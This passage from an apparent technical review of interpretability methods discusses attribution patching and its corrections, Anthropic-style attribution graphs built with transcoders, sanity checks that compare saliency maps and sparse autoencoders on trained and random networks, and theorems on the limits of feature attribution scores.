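Zhang and Wang calculate the second-order term for the whole network and add it, which takes one more backward pass. This applies second derivatives to components, which Zhang, Han and colleagues had suggested doing to fill a gap in their table. The correction can overshoot when the patch is large, so Zhang and Wang also split the patch into several steps. The next table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

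| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, working out which person is meant | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, working out which person is meant | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

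The correction works well where the original estimates were already fairly good, but it hardly helps for recalled facts. An error of half the range is enough to put the wrong heads into a circuit. Even on an easier task, attribution patching underestimated the effect of one GPT-2 head by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, although its exact effect ranked 7th.

First-order attribution can underestimate the effect of raising an attention score when the attention weight is small. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a small weight α becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.01, the score has to rise by about 4.6, which takes the weight to about 0.5 if the other scores stay the same. The gradient of the weight with respect to its score is initially α(1 − α), or 0.0099, so a first-order estimate predicts a weight of less than 0.06 after the same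 rise.

The accuracy of attribution patching depends on the model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) argues for the method but found only a weak relation between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as they should have been. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation in one robot-control model. Of all the changes tested, altering the directions in the instructions had the largest positive estimated effect, but its exact effect was negative.

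The errors follow a pattern, so they can be partly corrected. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that errors on a single prompt tend to share a sign. Their method therefore measures a small sample of components exactly, shifts all the other estimates by the sample's median error, and uses the remaining exact measurements to check the largest estimates. This lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using all the measurements for checks. On factual recall, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in each head's average effect by 75–79%. But these effects are averaged over many prompts, and someone investigating one output needs the estimate for that output.

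### How to build an attribution graph

Attribution patching scores each component's effect on the output. An *attribution graph* also scores the effects of internal features on one another, so a researcher can follow a chain of steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these graphs.

1. **Train a replacement for the neurons.** A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations, whereas a *transcoder* learns to predict a layer's output from its input, and so stands in for the computation itself. Anthropic uses a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each internal feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the neuron output of that layer and every later one. Substituting it for the model's neurons gives the *replacement model*.

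2. **Fit the replacement to one prompt.** The researchers run the original model and freeze its attention patterns and the numbers it uses to rescale activations. They then add *error terms*, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one.

3. **Draw the nodes.** These are the active internal features at each position, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely output tokens.

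4. **Calculate the edges.** The edge from a source s to a target t is A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t), where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the rate at which the target's input changes with it.

5. **Prune.** The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, counting indirect paths, and then the most influential edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

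6. **Label and group.** People examine texts that activate each internal feature and the tokens it promotes, and combine similar ones into *supernodes*.

7. **Intervene.** The researchers suppress or activate supernodes in the original model and compare the results with the graph.

The formula in step 4 is gradient times input again. Steps 1 and 2 make everything between two nodes linear, so the edges into a node add up to the input it receives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 3 and an error term contributes 1, then "say Austin" receives 2 + 3 + 1 = 6.

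The replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly on the chosen prompt only because its error terms contain whatever the transcoder misses. Without the error terms, a replacement built with the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million internal features had a reconstruction error of about 22%.

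Much of the evidence therefore comes from the interventions in step 7. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each internal feature in turn and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influence calculated from the graph. The replacement model agreed reasonably well with the original one layer after a change, but much less well over many layers. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one internal feature on another nearly has to match the graph. Indirect effects and changes in the model's answer are a stronger test.

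### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have produced this answer in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, or from a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

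Scores for the words of the prompt would not settle the matter, since "Dallas" and "capital" could score highly either way.

The attribution graph contains both routes, a longer one and a shortcut. In the longer one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote the name of a capital. Both branches feed into features that promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group in the original model:

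- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

Finally, they took the "California" features from the same prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt, and suppressed "Texas". The model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain why the model named the capital of California. The experiments do not measure how much of the normal answer comes from each route. The researchers often had to push activations to negative multiples of their original values to change an answer. Ameisen and colleagues take this as a sign that their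 interventions capture the mechanisms only partly.

*ADAG* (2026) notes that Arora and colleagues, who build circuits from neurons rather than transcoder features, found a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, so the result does not depend on one model or on transcoders.

The Dallas example is one of the successes, though. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. "Satisfying" is their own judgement, so another group might report a different figure, but they have the most reason to be generous.

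### What a graph leaves unexplained

Researchers on the functional side can reply that calculating the edges is easier than interpreting the components they connect. In the Dallas graph, the explanation depends on the word "Texas", which people chose by reading examples, not by calculating contributions. Ameisen and colleagues similarly criticize earlier automated patching methods for finding important components and connections without interpreting them.

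Labels can be wrong even for simple tasks. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one internal feature responds to sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. The researchers had looked at examples of ordinary text and mistaken such a feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They corrected the label by plotting the feature's activation for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plot completely describes what the feature computes on that range, but no comparable plot exists for a feature labeled "Texas".

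Some of this labelling is now automatic. *ADAG* groups nodes and describes what they respond to and promote. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a language model to write four or five variants of the original prompt, with different places or concepts, to help work out what each node stands for. These tools speed up functional interpretation but do not replace it with attribution.

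A second reply is that each graph holds for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues agree that their graphs are only "locally valid", and say the field should aim for connections that are valid everywhere. A label on one graph may also fail on the next. In twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", no single internal feature was active in all twelve. The transcoder has fixed weights between its features, which could in principle describe every prompt, but many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together. For addition, the researchers restricted the weights to the relevant features and obtained a readable account of the whole task, but they have had much less success elsewhere.

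Freezing attention also leaves out some of the most interesting computation, including how the model chooses which words to attend to. If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and then repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It does not show why the model attended to that word, which the older account of induction heads explains. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this made the graphs "essentially useless". When they studied a disguised request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the prompt were error terms, so they could not trace why the model refused.

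Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for building these graphs on models with public weights, and rightly describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

### What the shared mathematics settles

Zhang, Han and colleagues are right that the same techniques apply to inputs and internal components. The same formulas can score a pixel, a neuron or an edge between two internal features, and they fail in the same ways. For example, Shapley values for two neurons could not show whether a later part of the network combines the neurons' outputs by AND or by OR. Mathematical reasons for distrusting saliency maps are therefore equally reasons for caution with attribution patching.

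The shared formulas can score a neuron, but someone has to work out separately what it computes, whereas an input such as debt already has a known meaning. This matters in an example from Zhang, Han and colleagues, where attribution to inputs might show no reliance on sensitive information while attribution to components uncovers neurons that encode a bias. Ethnicity is not on the bank's application form, so it can never receive an input score. A component score could show that a neuron contributed heavily to a refusal, but the engineers would still have to find out what activates the neuron to discover that it combines postcode and first name into a guess at ethnicity.

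## Whether explanations depend on what the model learned

If an explanation stays the same after researchers replace all of a network's weights with random numbers, it does not depend on what the network learned. They have applied this test to both attribution and functional interpretability, and popular methods of each kind have failed it.

### Image classifiers with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of trained image classifiers layer by layer, from the output back towards the image. At each stage they compared the saliency map with the original. For Inception v3, the largest of their networks, this took 17 stages.

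They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. Such a network can only memorise which label belongs to which image. It reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map cannot be showing how images relate to their labels.

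Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. *Guided Backpropagation* failed, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. This method calculates the gradient but sets negative values to zero as they travel back through the neurons, which makes the maps look cleaner. *Guided Grad-CAM*, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed. On Inception v3, however, one of the four similarity measures grouped Grad-CAM's maps with those of the two methods that failed.

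Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. People could still make out the photographed bird in the maps after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels stayed similar if the researchers ignored plus and minus signs. When they included the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

### Why the bird stays visible

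Both methods multiply by the input, and randomising the weights does not change the input. The table shows four invented pixels from an image of a white digit on a black background.

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient, trained network | Score | Gradient, random network | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Edge of the digit | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | −3 | −0.6 |
| Digit | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
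| Digit | 1 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

The background scores zero with any weights, and bright pixels tend to get large scores, so a map that shows only the size of each score would show the digit whether the weights are trained or random. The difference is in the signs of the scores, which are random when the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying the same image by different sets of random numbers and finding that the image's structure dominated the result.

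They also compared saliency maps with the output of an *edge detector*, a simple program that marks sharp changes in an image and uses no trained model. Its output closely resembled several of the maps. It even marked parts of the image that seemed relevant to the classification, so a person who expected the network to use the bird would see the bird marked.

Part of the reason lies in the architecture. Take a network that passes one 3-by-3 filter over an image, replaces negative results with zero, and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is

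∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ aₖₗwₖₗ

where the sum runs over the nine filter positions that cover the pixel, the wₖₗ are the filter's weights, and aₖₗ is 1 if the neuron at that position is active and 0 if it is not. In a uniform patch of sky all nine neurons behave alike, so every pixel has the same gradient. At the outline of a bird some are active and others are not, and the gradient changes. This happens with random weights too. Adebayo and colleagues derived it for one layer and only suggest that something similar may hold for deeper networks.

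The failure means that Guided Backpropagation's maps of ordinary photographs do not reveal what a network learned, so they can't be used for debugging. The signed scores from Integrated Gradients did depend on the weights, so for that method the failure refutes only the claim that someone can check it by looking at the picture it produces.

Passing these tests proves little about a method, since a program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and coloured the pixels from its output would easily pass the weight test. Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as checks to run before using a method and as a step towards better evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

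### The choice of images

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) accept the principle but object to the images used to test it. In the standard collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a correct map for a trained network would highlight it. A random network might also respond mostly to the digit, and the two maps would then look alike even if the saliency method worked perfectly.

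In causal terms, the task is a *confounder*: it influences both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks:

effect(x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)]

S is the saliency map for image x, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The earlier study had in effect used only tasks where the difference in brackets was likely to be small.

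They then built tasks for which it should be large:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete. On intact digits, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one.
- **Digits and shapes.** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network needed.
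- **Pairs of photographs.** They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of classes. Its maps had positive scores on the espresso alone, while a random network's maps had them on both.

Plain gradients did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer gradients to Guided Backpropagation, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

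Their evidence consists mainly of example maps that readers compare by eye, which is a slight weakness in this debate, but it still shows that calling Guided Backpropagation "independent of the model" was too strong. It doesn't make the method much more useful for an ordinary photograph of a bird. If trained and random networks give the same map for that photograph, the map might be correct, but the user learns nothing from it about training.

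Sarpong and Commey's checklist still includes a test of whether explanations depend on what the model learned. Given Yona and Greenfeld's results, users of such a test should report the task along with the outcome.

### Neurons and falsifiability

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that saliency maps and studies of single neurons share a weakness. Researchers often present the attractive pictures these methods produce without a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. A map that highlights a cat's ears, or an image of ears that strongly activates one neuron, may feel like an explanation of how the network recognises cats, but no one has said what result would show that explanation to be wrong.

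Leavitt and Morcos list three assumptions that such pictures encourage about a neuron: that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a definite part of the task, and that it is typical of the network. They borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár to show how the first assumption can fail. If a neuron responds to random noise, a method that synthesises its ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise.

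According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on studying how models develop during training, Leavitt and Morcos showed that neurons that respond to only one class of image damage a network's performance. Intuition had suggested that these neurons were a promising route to interpretability, but the position paper describes them as a side effect of training. A neuron can be easy to interpret even if it doesn't help the network perform its task.

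The criticism applies much more to functional research that collects the examples that most activate a component, writes a label and stops there than to the work on curve detectors. The curve detector team drew new curves and rebuilt the neurons by hand, and either experiment could have shown that their explanation was wrong.

### Autoencoders on untrained language models

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few internal features, can produce thousands of such labels automatically. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual scores could distinguish an untrained language model from a trained one.

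They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using the trained version of each model and several random versions. Some random versions had new random numbers for all the weights, while one kept the learned *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token.

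A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained version. This agrees with earlier work on a one-layer model, where the scores separated trained from random weights.

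How can a random network have interpretable internal features? One explanation is that the text already contains them. Suppose the input to a layer is

x = Dz

where z is a long list of properties of the text, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and each column of D is the direction for one property. Multiplying by any matrix W, random or not, gives

Wx = (WD)z

The properties are still present and rare, and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder can find them again. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make activations sparser than the input, and they leave open which effect matters more.

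Features in random models tended to respond to one token or a few, whereas features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

So the result shows that a high average score is not enough to conclude that the model learned the features. The autoencoder may still have described the random model correctly, since a random network preserves information about its tokens. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may capture more from trained models than from random ones. An earlier study found this in chess models, although useful concepts in chess need not be rare in the way that words are.

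A forum post, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, summarises replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers. They accepted the results but thought the automatic scoring method explained part of them. This is consistent with the paper's conclusion that the scores are at fault.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the experiment. They kept the trained language model and made parts of the autoencoder random, in three restricted versions:

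- **Random directions.** The decoder, which holds the features' directions, keeps its random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Nearly random directions.** The decoder may learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle).
- **Random activation patterns.** The encoder's weights stay random, and only its thresholds and the decoder learn.

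In the paper's headline figures, restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. *Probing* means picking the one internal feature that best identifies a concept, such as a profession, and measuring how accurately it does so. *Editing* means changing features so that the model says, for example, that Paris is in Japan but still says that people there speak French. If these scores measure whether an autoencoder has found the model's real internal features, full training should have won easily.

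The headline figures slightly overstate how well the restricted versions did, because no single version achieved all of them. The table gives averages over three runs for one autoencoder design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. *Explained variance* is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
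| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random activation patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across all designs, layers and models, full training gave significantly better explained variance in 30 of 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20, so "nearly matched" is a fairer description than "matched". But the gaps in probing are small, and guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that having many features helps, because among 73,728 of them, a few will correlate with any given concept by chance.

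The nearly random version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can take the form

0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in such a large space a random r is almost at right angles to any particular internal feature. Training can therefore choose u to be that feature, and the result will have a similarity of about 0.6 with it. This leaves plenty of room for learning. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to about 0.3, editing fell to 0.68 and probing to 0.64. The remaining freedom thus explains some of the good results but probably not all of them.

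Interpretability scores need similar care because they measure when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. The encoder still learns when the directions are random, so its features may respond to something the model represents. Random activation patterns are a cleaner test. With them, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 in the design shown in the table. Full training averaged 0.90.

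### Autoencoders on synthetic data

Nobody knows the correct list of internal features for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some features were active far more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for every input, recovered 43%.

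When every feature was equally common, the contrast was even greater. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The related method BatchTopK, which sets the number of active units for a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered only 3 of 3,200, though it still explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's advantage did not appear in real language models, where its restricted versions again performed almost as well as the fully trained ones.

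These experiments show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without having found the right features. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

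### Problems with the scores

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the scores on a different set of artificial activations with known features. Probing was a reasonably good measure, since autoencoders that had found more accurate directions generally scored higher, but the scores soon reached their ceiling. In one version of the test, nearly every autoencoder exceeded 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This ceiling may help explain why restricted versions score so close to trained ones on real models.

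Two other standard scores did much worse. Both are computed by switching off selected internal features and checking whether a classifier loses only the intended concept. One score ranked an autoencoder whose features exactly matched the true ones below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. On Gemma, both could fall as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better. Chanin recommends abandoning both scores.

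In some other fields, reconstruction error distinguishes trained autoencoders from random ones more clearly. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with the random-directions version on models that summarise satellite data. For one of these models, the trained autoencoder left 8.4% of the variance unexplained and the random version 47%. In *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), a study of a model of patients' disease histories, the figures were 0.2% and 67%. Yet random directions beat the trained autoencoder on some measures of how strongly features were associated with particular medical contexts. So a feature can look meaningful to a doctor even if it comes from a set that reconstructs the model's activations badly.

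Good reconstruction also does not guarantee that an autoencoder's directions reflect what the model learned, as the synthetic experiments showed. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compared autoencoders trained from different random starts. In runs with limited computing power, reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving even though the directions from different runs were at most 1.5% more alike than random ones.

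### Random networks as a standard control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result with a version of BERT whose weights were completely random. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, although the model had learned nothing.

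The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on random networks with the same architecture and see whether the trained one stands out. If it beats all of B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is

p = 1 / (B + 1)

so 20 random networks are enough to get just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers can also randomise a single block, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model, depending on which explanation they want to rule out. Several of these controls require no retraining.

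*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many of the improvements in methods so far have themselves been statistical, such as random baselines. This is its reply to the possible objection that better methods will solve the problem without any new statistics. It also calls this kind of control a low bar, which is right because several incompatible explanations could all pass it.

Some functional explanations clearly depend on what the network learned. A random network does not add numbers modulo 113, so the ablations that Nanda and colleagues used would have had no accuracy to destroy. However, the paper cites evidence that causal abstraction, which tests an algorithm by swapping activations between inputs, can find algorithms in random networks. If the search for matching components is flexible enough, the algorithm may predict the results of the swaps even though the network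 does not implement it. A researcher who reports that an algorithm predicted the results of 95% of the swaps should therefore also report how well the same search did on a random network.

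## Whether explanations predict behaviour on other inputs

An applicant the bank has refused usually wants to know what would happen if they earned more or paid off a loan. People often use attribution scores to answer such questions, which are about inputs the network has not yet received. In one study of cancer trials, researchers calculated Shapley values for the eligibility rules and concluded that rules with values near zero had no effect on the trial's estimate of survival.

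Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, quote that study as an example of a common mistake. They proved that such conclusions from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods may be no more reliable than guesses.

### A test that the scores cannot pass

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's question as a statistical test. The user picks one input, such as income, and a distance δ. They then compare two hypotheses about how the output behaves while income stays within δ of its current value. Under H₀ the output might rise with income, and under H₁ it might fall. The user sees only the attribution scores, and applies some rule h that turns them into a probability of rejecting H₀. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

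specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(scores) among all models that fit H₀

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(scores) among all models that fit H₁

A perfect rule would have a value of 1 for both. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects H₀ with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. The theorem is that for every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, and for every rule h,

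specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than ignoring them.

The proof requires two assumptions. First, the baseline must include some values of the input outside the interval around its current value, as a form full of zeros or a single distant training example normally would. Second, the model class must be rich enough that, for any behaviour the user asks about, it contains functions that behave that way inside the interval and follow straight lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

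The straight lines do the work in the proof. Suppose an applicant's income, on some scale, is 0, the interval runs from −1 to 1, and the baseline is 3. Two invented models depend on income alone:

| | Output between −1 and 1 | Slope above 1 | Output at the baseline | Score at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | x | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model Q | −x | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A small rise in income helps the applicant under model P and hurts them under model Q, but income gets a score of zero in both. Changing the slope for incomes above 1 could produce any other score without changing anything inside the interval. For instance, slopes of −1.5 for P and −0.5 for Q would give both a score of 2. Since the score is the same for both models, the user's rule must return the same probability p for both. Its specificity is then at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p, which gives the inequality.

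Two models can have the same scores, as in the example of the AND and OR banks. The theorem shows that for any difference in behaviour the user wants to detect, some pair of models has exactly that difference and identical scores. Two models can also behave identically near the applicant's form and receive different scores.

### A negative score for an input that raises the output

Functions with sudden bends may look contrived, but a simple curve has the same problem. Take

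f(x) = x² − x

at x = 1, with a baseline that is √0.75 or −√0.75 with equal probability. The output at x = 1 is 0. The average output over the baseline is 0.75, because x² is 0.75 in both cases and the two values of x cancel out. With only one input, completeness fixes the score:

score = f(1) − average of f over the baseline = 0 − 0.75 = −0.75

The slope is 2x − 1, which equals +1 at x = 1. Raising x to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11, so the negative score does not mean that a higher x would lower the output.

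The score is correct, because the output at x = 1 is 0.75 below the average for the baseline. But the score does not show how the output changes when x changes slightly.

Bilodeau and colleagues also asked how often the sign is misleading, using the family f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For baselines like this one, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs in between a quarter and half of cases. With n = 2 and the baseline above, the signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, about 31% of the time. This partly answers the objection that the theorem concerns only the worst possible model.

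### Experiments on trained networks

Real networks come from training on real data, which might favour functions for which the scores work. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. For 20 examples per network, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the true effect on the output. They then tested whether attribution scores could predict the answers to two questions:

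- **Recourse:** would raising this input increase the output more than lowering it?
- **Spurious features:** does the output respond strongly to this input? A user might ask this about a watermark on an X-ray, which ought to have no influence.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with one that set each input to its minimum, but it was often close to random guessing with either.

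Plain gradients, LIME and *SmoothGrad*, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. All three use only the model's behaviour near the example. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables can be quite simple, so the slope at one point is a good guide to the model's behaviour nearby. Even these methods failed in many cases, and users can't tell from the scores which cases those are.

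On images, every method performed close to chance. This is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it sounds, because the experiments changed single pixels, whereas people normally use the maps to find whole regions.

### When scores do carry information

The theorem does not apply to every kind of model. For example, a linear model's gradient describes it everywhere. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out how much a user must know about a model before an explanation adds anything. They start with all the functions the model might be, given what the user knows, and keep those that match the model's output for one input. An explanation is *informative* if, on some random sample of other inputs, it rules out a set of predictions that was possible before.

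| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with a limited slope that changes only gradually |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| *Anchor*: a rule such as "debt below 1", with the share of matching cases that get the same decision | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees of limited depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
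| *Counterfactual*: a changed input that gets a different decision | Differentiable functions and trees of any depth, if the input need not be the closest one | Trees of limited depth, or all of these functions if it is the closest one |

Limiting how steep a function can be is not enough to make its gradient predict behaviour on other inputs, because the slope could still change completely on a form slightly different from the applicant's. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also holds under such a limit.

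Günther and colleagues prove that if one SHAP explanation is uninformative about a class of models, so is any finite number of them. This undermines the common practice of averaging many SHAP values to learn about a model as a whole, but only under a strict standard. They count explanations as informative only if a user can rule something out with certainty. Many explanations might still help a user make good guesses, which they leave to future research.

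Their positive results are modest too, since an explanation counts as informative even if it rules something out only in a tiny region. Still, they suggest a remedy for simple models. A bank that uses a shallow decision tree could state the tree's depth along with the SHAP values, but it would rarely know a comparable limit for a large neural network.

Users can also ask only about very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient then reliably shows whether the output responds to an input, whereas complete and linear methods can still fail because their scores depend on a distant baseline. But how small the change must be depends on how fast the slope changes, so the user again needs to know something about the model.

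The most dependable remedy is to state the question precisely and run the model. An applicant who asks whether a specific pay rise would reverse the refusal needs one query. Checking a whole range takes more. Suppose the output should stay at zero while one input moves across a range of width δ, and the user wants to detect any departure as large as ε. If the output's slope never exceeds L, a test with n random queries has a specificity of 1 and

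sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

A bump of height ε with sides no steeper than L is at least 2ε/L wide, so a random query has a fair chance of landing on it. With L = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, each query has a 20% chance. Ten queries detect the bump 89% of the time, and twenty 99%.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 queries to reach a sensitivity above 90%. That number is practical for many models, but the number needed for a photograph with thousands of pixels is not.

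### Predicting activations from a description

Querying a network shows only how it behaves on the inputs someone thought to try. Kästner and Crook argued for functional interpretability on the grounds that a description of a component should also cover inputs nobody has tried. If it does, someone who has read a neuron's description should be able to predict its activations on new inputs.

In 2023 OpenAI researchers automated this test. A language model reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation for every token of a text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Later systems set the model an easier task, such as judging whether a text contains anything that fits the description. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), one of these systems, Delphi, cut the cost by a factor of about 150. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model instead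 writes five texts that should activate the component and five that should not, and the researchers compare the activations.

A description can also score well for the wrong reasons. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine a neuron that activates for pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron activates for the dogs and the cat.

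| Description | Share of activating images that fit it | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | Overlap of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

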